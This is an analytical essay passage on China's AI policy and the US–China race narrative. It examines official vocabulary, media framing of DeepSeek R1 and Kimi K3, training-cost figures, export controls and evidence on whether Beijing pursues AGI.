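Chinese academics learn the approved vocabulary as part of their jobs. In May 2025 the propaganda office of Beijing Institute of Technology issued a reading guide for all staff and students, *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025). It listed Xi's Politburo speech on AI as compulsory (必学) and an article on seizing the "historic opportunity" of AI as optional. A year later, Party members in the mathematics school at East China Normal University in Shanghai received *数学科学学院党员学习材料* (2026), the 92nd study pack in a series. It opened with a speech by Xi on the five-year plan and included the government's programme for AI in education.

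Scholars who have studied these texts know which phrases are safe and have good reason to use them in grant applications and newspaper columns, although neither document forbids anyone to write anything. Companies also pay attention to official wording. The China specialist Samm Sacks, who attended the Shanghai conference, described officials using "careful language on stage", which companies would then interpret and try to follow. Her account appears in *Forum*, a collection of responses to Xi's speech published by DigiChina, Stanford University's project on Chinese technology policy.

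Censorship limits debate on some topics more than others, and writers can argue quite freely about how China should develop AI. Yang, a professor at Beihang University, attacked the "worship of large models" (大模型崇拜) in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?", 2026), an essay Qiushi reprinted from another Party journal. He complained that Chinese researchers are used to following paths that others have opened, and wrote that China had not yet fundamentally ended others' control over its supply of high-end training chips (高端训练芯片受制于人).

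Yang's admission is valuable evidence, but it isn't dissent, because it repeats Xi's own diagnosis and so supports his policy. A year earlier, Xi had told the Politburo that China must face its weaknesses and master high-end chips. It would be much riskier to publish an article arguing that the Party's secrecy gives Americans reason to fear Chinese AI, or that Beijing's talk of sharing is a bid for influence. So if Chinese scholars all praise Xi's initiative in print, we learn very little about what they think.

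Even the leaders' domestic statements reach the public in edited form. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed out in the DigiChina collection that Xi's richest remarks on AI had come at Politburo sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries. Comparing what he says at home and abroad therefore largely means comparing two texts that officials prepared for release.

### Does China only cooperate?

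The day before Xi spoke in Shanghai, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in the city. Xi's promises in his speech were real offers, but the training places come to about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, which has well over a hundred countries.

Western reporters disagreed about how to describe the speech. The Associated Press headlined its article *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026), while Vaid (2026), writing for Germany's DW in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, described "AI diplomacy to challenge US dominance". The speech could easily be both, since Xi had told the scientists in Beijing that he wanted more influence over international rules, and an organisation based in Shanghai is an obvious way to get it.

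In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls the new body "China's bid to compete with the US on global AI governance". She also thinks the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. This resembles the White House adviser David Sacks's idea of victory, a world that runs on American technology. Chinese officials, unlike American ones, describe the spread of their technology as sharing rather than winning.

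Chinese open models can be useful to the people who adopt them even when they are released for strategic reasons. A software company in Nairobi that downloads Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever Moonshot or the Chinese government does later, so it depends on China less than it would if it rented access to a model on a Chinese server. It would still rely on Moonshot for the next version. Arcesati notes media reports that Beijing may restrict access to some Chinese open models, and Schaefer adds that Chinese companies may want to stop giving away models that cost so much to train.

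Beijing also protects technology for its own reasons. In April 2026, *Global Times* ran an editorial explaining "China's decision to halt the Manus acquisition", the sale of an AI start-up with Chinese founders. The decision may have been reasonable, but it is inconsistent with water-flow thinking. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that the promised respect for every culture would extend to Taiwan, where developers are building a language model on local data to reduce their dependence on Chinese models.

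### Have American controls failed?

The *Global Times* editorial asserts that American restrictions "have failed to contain China's progress". If Washington meant to stop Chinese developers altogether, the editorial is right, as Kimi K3 shows. But the first export controls were meant only to deny China the best chips, and Chinese writers contradict *Global Times* on whether they did.

Yang's essay is one example. Another is Huanqiu's *开局之年首次考察,习近平总书记关注科技自立自强* (2026), a commentary on Xi's February visit to a Beijing technology park. It says that "stranglehold" problems (卡脖子, literally "gripping the neck") in key technologies are still prominent, and that China must escape a cycle of catching up and falling behind. It recommends "changing lanes to overtake" (换道超车), a metaphor that implies a race.

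Some Chinese admissions that the United States is ahead appear in English. In Beijing Review's *Balancing capability and responsibility* (2026), Huang Ning and Wang Shuang write that the United States has strong advantages in chips and computing infrastructure and still leads in foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. They put China about six months behind, the same as the usual Western estimate.

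Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been able to buy every Nvidia chip they wanted, so a six-month gap does not show that the controls had no effect. China's chip shortage does not show that the controls were wise either, since they also gave Beijing a reason to build a rival industry. The triumphant version has less support than either claim. In *Global Times*, Chen and Gu support it with the size of Shanghai's chip cluster and a quotation from the founder of Moore Threads, which sells Chinese-made chips and therefore gains from self-reliance. They also boast that China holds the most AI patents, which is no stronger as evidence here than it was in The Week.

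### Surveillance and the armed forces

Xi's speech in Shanghai covered factories, homes, weather and civilisation. He warned against "abuses and malicious use" of AI, but did not mention surveillance or weapons. Heads of state normally leave out such subjects at trade fairs, as do American executives. The omission matters more when official writers compare the two countries, because they often discuss only one country's military.

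Zhou, for example, cites foreign reports that the US military used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran. Zhou's paragraph on Chinese policy covers low costs, open source and global governance but doesn't mention the Chinese military, which was already buying AI in 2020, according to CSET's study of purchasing records. The essay also mentions mass surveillance, but as one of the risks that a UNESCO agreement is meant to prevent.

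In *Global Times*, Chen and Gu praise an AI assistant from iFlytek that helps doctors write medical records. They do not mention that in October 2019 the US Commerce Department put iFlytek and several other Chinese technology companies on its export blacklist, accusing them of involvement in repression and high-tech surveillance in Xinjiang. Washington is hardly a neutral judge of Chinese companies, and readers might have found the charge unconvincing, but the article gave them no chance to consider it.

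Chinese media openly cover military technology. The newspaper page that carried Xi's July speech to scientists also celebrated Ben De, a winner of the country's highest science prize, for designing radar for combat aircraft. Yang's essay briefly recommends treating AI as part of China's national security capability. The media leave out the army and the police mostly when they present AI as a shared good, which would be harder to do if they mentioned either.

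### Where official critics have a point

Official outlets often quote American politicians accurately, and the quotations can be damaging. *Science and Technology Daily* reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that the "biggest risk" in AI, ahead of safety or lost jobs, was China surpassing the United States. If he meant it, the Chinese complaint that Washington puts the contest first is correct.

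China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), an August editorial, rightly criticises the suggestion by some American politicians that Beijing was behind local opposition to data centres. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and regular guest on Fox News, said that Chinese money was funding protest groups in Utah. He later admitted that he had no evidence, and Fox apologised on air. The editorial's wider point, that Americans can accuse China without having to prove it, also applies to Altman's claim about a Manhattan Project and to the $70 billion that no one could trace.

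*China Daily* makes a weaker argument when it accuses Washington of hypocrisy for calling Chinese AI dangerous while using Chinese models. American companies build on those models, as Edelman reported, and the editorial says that a new voluntary framework exempts them from government safety tests. But the businesses that want a cheap model are mostly not the politicians who want to ban it. *China Daily* groups them together as "Washington", which is the same mistake as in American headlines that use "China" for Moonshot, the army and the Communist Party.

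## DeepSeek in 2025: one model reported in opposite ways

DeepSeek, the AI affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released two models within a month. V3, released in late December 2024, was a general-purpose model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1, released on 20 January 2025, was V3 trained further to reason through a problem in writing before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in mathematics and science, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). Anyone could download R1, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview.

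The stock market took a week to react. The Indian news site ThePrint reported that DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's App Store by Sunday 26 January. On Monday Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in stock market history. The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment" in a social media post quoted in ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. Senator Chuck Schumer took up the phrase and spoke of a "wake-up call". On 14 February Xinhua celebrated R1 as 横空出世, an arrival out of nowhere, and said it had put China ahead of the United States.

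These accounts disagree about whether R1 was good news, but both present it as a sudden event in a contest between countries. However, DeepSeek had published V3, along with its design and training cost, a month before the crash. Sputnik is also an odd comparison, because the Soviet state launched the satellite and Americans could only watch it, whereas a private company released R1 and let Americans copy it.

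The Columbia Journalism Review observed that much of the media coverage viewed the story "through a geopolitical lens". Monash Lens' *DeepSeek's AI* (2025) reported that even the model's openness came across as a threat to the American lead. The Shanghai philosopher Wang Xingfu punned on the two reactions in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* ("Technological Breakthroughs and Reflections on Risk in the AI Era", 2025), writing that DeepSeek had dazzled (惊艳) the world but frightened (惊吓) its American competitors and the capital markets.

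Share price moves on the day Nvidia fell 17 percent fit a worry about chip sales better than a worry that America was losing to China. Meta's shares rose 1.9 percent and Amazon's barely moved, although both companies develop their own AI models. Both also buy enormous numbers of chips, so if R1 meant that AI needed less hardware, that was bad for Nvidia but possibly good for them. The pattern isn't perfect, because Alphabet and Microsoft did fall, and Taboga warns that companies were also reporting their earnings at the time.

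### One chip, four meanings

In *AI is Discursive, AI is Material* (2026), Liu and Widder compared how four groups discussed DeepSeek in the months after R1 came out. They used government texts for American official views; Xinhuanet, Xinhua's website, for Chinese official views; Reddit for the American public; and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, for the Chinese public. They traced the political stories each group attached to three physical things: chips (sovereignty), data centres (scale) and files of model weights (openness).

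DeepSeek had trained its models on H800s, less powerful chips that Nvidia made to sell in China under the export controls. American official texts presented the problem as gaps in those controls. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips "while skirting US export controls", and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. By contrast, Xinhuanet wrote that Washington had tried to "strangle" (扼杀) Chinese industry, and that DeepSeek had shattered the illusion that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI.

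The two publics had other concerns. Reddit users mostly connected the chip with Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running AI on its chips. This fit poorly with either government's story. The engineers may not be typical, though. According to ThePrint, the general mood of Chinese online discussion was that R1 had seriously shaken American dominance.

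R1 seemed to show that a good model needed far less computing power than American companies had assumed, yet neither government gave up on adding more. American officials argued that efficient Chinese models strengthened the case for energy dominance and faster construction. On openness, Xinhuanet wrote that Chinese companies had gone from benefiting from open-source work to contributing to it, and had broken through a "technology blockade".

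Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race helps to create its own evidence. Officials use the claim that there is a race to authorise spending, restrictions and new institutions. Because these are real and expensive, people then cite them as proof of one, which justifies more of the same. For example, American controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip, the H800. A Chinese laboratory did well with it, and the laboratory's success became an argument for tighter controls.

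This is plausible, but comparing texts can't show that officials would have acted differently without the race story. Companies also had an ordinary commercial reason to build data centres. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga explains this by the Jevons paradox, which is that when something becomes cheaper, people often use so much more of it that total consumption rises. Race talk also doesn't always lead to tighter controls. The Trump administration, for example, decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to China.

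The four sets of texts also differ in kind. A news agency and a congressional committee have different jobs, and many Reddit users are not American. None of the sets includes American newspapers, so the study can show how officials and internet users saw DeepSeek but not how the Western press reported it.

### The "$6 million model"

The most famous number about DeepSeek, $5.576 million, is an estimate of the cost of training its V3 model. In V3's technical report, DeepSeek said that training had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one chip) and multiplied this by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. With 2,048 H800 chips, the training would take about eight weeks.

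The rent was hypothetical, as heise online's *DeepSeek* explains, and the total doesn't include the price of buying the chips. If each cost $20,000, the 2,048 chips would have cost about $41 million. DeepSeek also warned that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It leaves out salaries because it counts only chip time. Heise online judged that the figure was probably a small part of the total cost.

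A shortened version of the cost claim appeared almost immediately. On 26 December the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model "for less than $6 million", which was fair if "train" meant the final run. In early February *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) gave V3's cost as about one-fiftieth of that of comparable models. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) gives "under $6 million" as the reported training cost of R1, but that figure was for V3.

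Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* objected that the cited numbers were "not yet true". An edit later clarified that the problem was mostly the public's reaction, because DeepSeek itself had stated the figure's limits.

The claim of one-fiftieth is also doubtful. Taboga cites Stanford University's AI Index, which estimated the computing cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $79 million, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at $192 million. V3's figure is between one-fourteenth and one-thirty-fourth of these. Even these ratios overstate how much less computing V3 used. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as V3, although its estimated cost was 30 times as high. Most of the remaining difference comes from the assumed price of a GPU-hour, which works out at about $5.50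 in Stanford's estimate for Llama, against DeepSeek's $2.

An elevenfold saving is still remarkable, and some people doubted it. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate how much computing a model like V3 should need, given its size and the amount of text it learned from. The estimate is about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. The formulas can't show how much computing DeepSeek used on failed experiments, but they make its figure for the final run believable. The close match also suggests that V3 followed the known relationship between a model's size and the computing it needs. V3 saved computing partly by dividing the model into many "experts" and using only a few of them for each token.

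In September 2025, DeepSeek published the cost of R1 itself in a peer-reviewed paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company ran 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours to train an experimental version called R1-Zero, then for about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is roughly 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

Adding the $294,000 to V3's figure gives $5.87 million, so "under $6 million" happens to be right for the chip time in the final training of both models, but it is not the cost of developing R1. Quoting only the $294,000 would mislead people even more, because nobody could have trained R1 for that amount without already having V3.

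Investors who thought $6 million was the total cost would have overestimated how much cheaper AI had become to develop. But they also had better evidence, since R1's price to customers was about one-twenty-seventh of o1-preview's, and its public weights let other companies run the model and compete on price.

### What R1 showed about export controls

Critics of the export controls could point out that Washington had tried to keep the best chips out of China and a Chinese company had still nearly matched the best American models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that export controls "cannot completely prevent" a country from developing such models. Some observers went further and saw DeepSeek as proof that the rules were, in ChinaFile's words, "at best futile and at worst counterproductive". R1's efficiency also gave new support to the argument that the controls spur Chinese innovation.

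In a reply to Anthropic's Dario Amodei in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese AI engineer argued more broadly that AI progress builds on published papers, shared code and common engineering practices. The engineer said no export rule covers these, so advances made in one country soon reach the others.

Supporters of the controls could reply that the rules had allowed the H800 through. R1 showed what a talented team could do with decent hardware, and that is an argument against weak controls more than strict ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that money was not the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy. MERICS, a German research institute, also found that hardware problems were holding back the wider use of Chinese models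 even as the models caught up.

Amodei, who supported the controls, was thinking about later models. In the engineer's summary, he asked what would happen if China had millions of advanced chips by 2026 or 2027. He expected the United States to pull away as each generation of AI strengthened the next, unless China had those chips. In that case, China could keep up and the contest might last a long time.

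If better methods replace chips, chip controls will matter less as those methods improve, but if they make each chip more useful, a laboratory with good methods and plenty of chips will still beat one with good methods alone. The growth in chip sales after R1 favours the second view. So R1, like the six-month gap in 2026, does not show that the controls had no effect. They could still limit how many people Chinese companies served and how much their next models improved.

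### Kimi K3, eighteen months later

When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (17 July in Beijing), journalists compared it with DeepSeek. *Kimi K3 sparks new 'DeepSeek moment,' reshaping AI's winners and losers* (Yang, 2026) declared a second "DeepSeek moment", while *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) asked whether the launch was one. ChinaTechNews also revived the Sputnik comparison in *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026). In the Washington Examiner, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) described Moonshot as "quickly catching up". The summary line of The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) said that Beijing was "targeting global dominance", the same inflated paraphrase that reporters had used for the 2017 plan.

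Yang's article, for the Taiwanese technology site Digitimes, said that K3 performed comparably to leading American models on several tasks "at only a fraction of the cost". That had been true of R1. Taboga's figures show how different K3 was:

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $2.19 | $15 |
| Price of a leading American model | $60 (o1-preview) | $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
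| Change in the S&P 500 share index | −1.5 percent | −1.5 percent |
| Change in Nvidia's share price | −17.0 percent | −4.6 percent |
| Change in Zhipu AI's share price | Not listed | −35.1 percent |

Even the price per token makes K3 look cheaper than it is, because it used about twice as many tokens as the typical model. Running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, 29 percent less than the $3,443 it cost with GPT-5.6 Sol. The same tests cost only $712 with GLM-5.2, a somewhat weaker model from Zhipu, another Chinese company.

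A race between countries does not easily explain the largest losses in the table's second column. After a Chinese company's great success, the shares that fell furthest were those of its Chinese competitors Zhipu and MiniMax. Taboga's explanation is that investors saw a new supplier at the existing price, which hurt companies that sold similar models and had little else to offer. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which have many other businesses, hardly fell.

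Chinese business writers noticed this within days. TMTPost's *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达* ("After Kimi K3's Release, It Isn't Nvidia That's Panicking Most") opened with the falls at Zhipu and MiniMax. A column on the technology site DoNews said K3 was not sold at the "cabbage price" (白菜价) typical of Chinese models. It called K3 a new reason for a sell-off already under way, and also mentioned rising oil prices and disappointing company results. By contrast, a TechTimes headline that Taboga cites said "Kimi K3 wipes $3.3 trillion from chip stocks", which attributes the week's whole fall in chip shares to one model.

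Liu's article in the *South China Morning Post* handled the comparison with DeepSeek more carefully. It described fears that China was only weeks behind, but reported in its subheading that analysts expected demand for computing power to keep rising, as it had after R1. Alibaba, which owns the paper, also backs Moonshot, as the article notes in a photo caption.

The American government's response had changed more than the headlines had. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, wrote on X that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and had used more of them in Thailand. He also accused the company of large-scale distillation, training its model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) attributed the chip accusation to the White House in its headline and added in the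 standfirst that Nvidia's boss disagreed. ChinaTechNews reprinted the article as *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), dropping "White House" from the headline and so presenting the accusation as fact.

The *South China Morning Post* covered both sides. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported the accusation. Later that day, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported researchers' replies that nobody had produced evidence of distillation and that K3 contained real technical innovations. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can copy some of a competitor's outputs and also develop its own techniques. Anthropic had complained in February that Moonshot was behind about 3.4 million fraudulent queries to its Claude models, but Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied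 using such data for K3.

K3 restarted the argument over export controls, this time with less agreement about the facts. If Moonshot trained it on smuggled or rented GB300s, the controls need better enforcement, but if it managed without them, there is more reason to doubt that enforcement would help. Either way, Moonshot was short of hardware, and within days it had to pause new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone who wanted one.

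*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes an argument in Silicon Valley over whether to prohibit Chinese open models. On 24 July, Nvidia and many other companies, including most American AI laboratories, published a letter that set out the drawbacks of such bans. They titled it "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", framing even the case for keeping Chinese models available in terms of the US staying ahead.

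Some Chinese engineers also describe themselves as caught in a race, though mainly with other companies rather than with the United States. In September 2026 the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that AI would soon match him at the specialised programming he loved. He explained that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). But he also named an American opponent, Anthropic, which he did not trust to share the most advanced AI.

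## What China is trying to achieve with AI

A government racing to AGI would probably declare it a goal, concentrate money and computing power on it, keep the work secret, and give up other aims that got in the way. A racer might not do all four. The managers of the Manhattan Project hid their goal from nearly everyone, while American AI companies announce theirs to potential investors. But it would be odd to say that a government was racing if it did none of them. Chinese companies need a separate assessment because their founders may have different goals from the Politburo.

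### What the plans say

The State Council's 2017 plan, which set the target for 2030, mentions AGI once, in a phrase about research on "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories". Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, treats this as a passing reference. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, cites it as evidence that general intelligence was "a core research target and policy horizon" from the start. One phrase in a long plan is weak evidence for that, but it does show that officials had heard of AGI and were willing to promote research on it.

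Later documents have produced similar disagreements, partly because 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI, is ambiguous. The term appeared in the official summary of a Politburo meeting in 2023, and an article in *People's Daily* then contrasted it with "specialised AI", which can do only one kind of task. Chan concludes that the leaders meant something more modest than AGI. But the article says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can apply what it has learned to unfamiliar tasks, as people do. That is close to the usual definition of AGI. Its example, however, is a system that combines text, images and speech, which ordinary chatbots could soon do.

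That year the Beijing city government issued measures to promote 通用人工智能. Chan finds mostly the usual support for computing, data, models and applications in them. The Jamestown Foundation quotes a line about "exploring new paths toward AGI" through brain-inspired systems and embodied AI, which learns by acting in the world through a robot or other machine. Both descriptions are accurate. The city supported research that office software does not require, but Chan sees no sign that officials expected it to transform society.

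The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 sets targets for the use of AI and does not mention AGI. The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These percentages are loosely defined, since a phone with a built-in assistant might count as a smart device. By 2035, the State Council expects China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society". The initiative's resemblance to Internet+, a 2015 programme that promoted online services, suggests that officials see AI as the next technology to spread through the economy.

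The Jamestown Foundation argues that the State Council in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark by relying on agents and large models. By that standard, almost any government that wanted hospitals to use chatbots would be pursuing AGI. But the absence of the term "AGI" from the State Council's programme is also weak evidence that China isn't pursuing it, because a programme about adoption has little reason to discuss a technology that doesn't exist yet.

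China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, says the country will "explore pathways toward the development of" 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". The next sentence of the plan promotes general-purpose large models (通用大模型). Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan treats these as separate things, so "general-purpose AI" is no longer a safe translation of the first term. But "explore" is a cautious verb, and the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI. The plan expresses less urgency about AGI than about semiconductors, for which it calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, as Chan (2026) told a House committee in April.

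Several Chinese companies have said that AGI is their goal. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI", using the English abbreviation, so the term does not depend on translation. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), said the company's original purpose was to explore what AGI ultimately is. Yang Zhilin said he named Moonshot after his mission to reach AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AI would go beyond AGI and become a superintelligence able to improve itself.

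Some of this is marketing. Zhang gave one such interview shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public, and Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai where the joke is that it's "all about bubbles". But American founders also have shares to sell, and few people take that as evidence that they don't want to build AGI.

### Money and computing power

American companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese ones. In April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a total of $650 billion that year. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese developers, planned to invest a little more than $53 billion over three years, about what the four American companies would spend in a month. By October, the American companies had raised their plans for the year to as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune.

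| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Planned investment | Alibaba: over $53 billion in three years | Four companies: $650 billion in 2026 |
| Funding for one AI developer | Zhipu: about $2 billion, including its share sale | OpenAI: $13 billion from Microsoft alone |
| AI chips | Huawei and Cambricon: about 1.25 million planned for 2026, in the whole country | Hundreds of thousands in the largest data centres |

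The investment and chip figures come from Chan, and the funding comparison comes from Transformer. The figures are incomplete for both countries. The Chinese column leaves out ByteDance and Tencent, and construction costs less in China, so the dollar figures probably overstate the real gap, though it would still be very large.

Counting chips understates the gap between the US and China, because Nvidia's best chips are far more powerful than Huawei's. Huawei partly makes up for this by linking hundreds of chips into one system, which uses more electricity. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the AI chips sold there in 2025. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, so they make leading chips slowly and have to discard many of them. They hope to increase production from 20,000 to 100,000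 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) a year within a year or two.

China has the advantage in electricity. David Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that China has more spare grid capacity and is adding more, while American developers wait a long time for a connection. But electricity can't replace chips, and Chan told the committee that if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI, the United States would have "the decisive advantage".

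The Chinese government has also announced 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites as a sign that Beijing is taking an interest in advanced AI. This appears to be the $138 billion venture capital fund that Chan describes, since the sums match. Embodied AI is one of the fund's main targets. However, a fund of this kind is meant to draw private investors into many companies, so the total is not a government AI budget or funding for a single AGI project.

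The government has also not gathered the country's computing power in one place. According to Transformer, any serious state-led effort to build AGI at scale would require this. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, reports that the new Five-Year Plan gives Beijing control over where data centres go, but the purpose was to stop local governments from building ones that had too few customers or too little electricity. A planned national network will let companies rent capacity that others aren't using. Chan saw no sign in February that the government was taking over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent.

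The lack of a central Chinese project is evidence about the state, but very little evidence about Chinese companies. American companies are plainly racing, and the American government has not taken over Microsoft's data centres either. Chinese companies fall short on the criterion of concentrating resources mainly because they have fewer resources to concentrate.

China has one effort that Chan calls "Manhattan Project-like", but its purpose is to make chips. Huawei coordinates a network of factories and equipment makers, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the advanced lithography machine that the Dutch company ASML is barred from selling to China. A working version is probably years away. China could want its own chip industry because it expects a long race to AGI, or because it wants to be less vulnerable to sanctions. The timing favours the second explanation, because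 the effort accelerated after the American restrictions on Huawei and again after the 2022 export controls.

### Secrecy and sacrifice

In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Beijing responded cautiously, trying to balance imports against the needs of its own chipmakers. A government in a hurry to build AGI would have bought as many of the chips as it could. Chan treats Beijing's caution as one of three signs that China is not racing, along with its scattered computing power and official support for open models.

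The H200 decision is the best evidence of the three because the government was willing to slow down Chinese developers, who badly needed the chips, to protect another aim. That makes little sense if the leaders think AGI will arrive in two years and give the winner lasting power, but it would make sense if they expected a fifteen-year contest in which the ability to make chips at home mattered more than a quick gain. The decision is therefore better evidence of when Beijing expects AGI to matter than of whether Beijing wants it.

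Open models are weaker evidence of China's aims. Publishing a model's weights suggests that it isn't meant to be a secret weapon, but a company that is behind also gains customers and goodwill this way, and it may stop if it gets ahead. Meanwhile, the government has become more protective of the people who work on AI. *The three main doctrines* cites reports that officials warned leading figures in Chinese AI not to travel to the United States, where they might be detained or pressed for confidential information.

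A secret Chinese AGI project cannot be ruled out. Chan argues that a government trying to conceal an interest in AGI would probably stop company founders from discussing it in public, though it could also allow such talk as cover. The chip shortage is stronger evidence against a secret project on the scale of the largest American data centres, which would need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Chinese companies would notice if that many went missing.

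### The case that there is no race to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* makes the best-known case against the race story. As quoted in *The three main doctrines*, he writes that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and that almost everyone promoting the stronger versions of the story is in the West. He says the idea of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one.

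He does not dismiss AGI, and thinks AI could plausibly give the leader a permanent advantage at some point. He also sees a problem with any test like the one used here. Some officials will want to win a race to superintelligence, while others will think the idea is fantasy but want to stay ahead in an important "normal" technology, and both groups will support many of the same policies. An outsider who sees a government subsidising chips and data centres can't easily tell which group is in charge.

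In a September 2025 essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke write that most influential Chinese policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. These advisers think today's methods are promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders mainly want to move the economy away from low-cost exports, and they want AI to help. The essay is right that this is a different goal from reaching AGI, though an economy full of advanced AI would also make China a stronger rival.

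In his testimony to the House committee, Chan describes the multiple races he sees instead. In the race for efficiency, Chinese developers often store a model's numbers in a less precise form, which saves memory and computing at some risk to quality. Another race is for adoption, where price matters a great deal. Osaji puts the cost of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at about $1.71 per million tokens, compared with $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese open models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but American companies still earn much more from their models.

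The third race is to build AI into physical products. Unitree, a Chinese company, says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and carmakers are testing them on assembly lines. Chan notes, however, that the American companies Waymo and Tesla are widely seen as the leaders in self-driving cars.

He offers three reasons why Beijing is less interested than Washington in reaching AGI first. Chinese policymakers are unsure that present methods will get there soon. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, which had no single winner. They also seem to doubt that the first country to build AGI would keep its advantage. At a meeting at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent, said that once others have shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and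 sometimes do better. If Yao is right, China would lose little by coming second and could avoid the leader's mistakes, but it could lose a great deal if AI starts to improve itself quickly.

Three other specialists support parts of this account in Transformer. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Party has long judged technologies by what they can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time. Graham Webster of Stanford says most Chinese discussion contains no "epic, messianic narrative" about AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, argues that spreading AI through the economy suits China because it has strong industry, plentiful sector-specific data and many mid-level engineers.

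China's history fits Sheehan's description. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces the government's practical view of AI to Deng Xiaoping, who came to power in 1978 and made science and technology the driver of progress in farming, industry and defence. But Deng wanted technology to make China strong as well as rich, and a government with this view could still want to beat the United States.

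### The case that China is pursuing AGI

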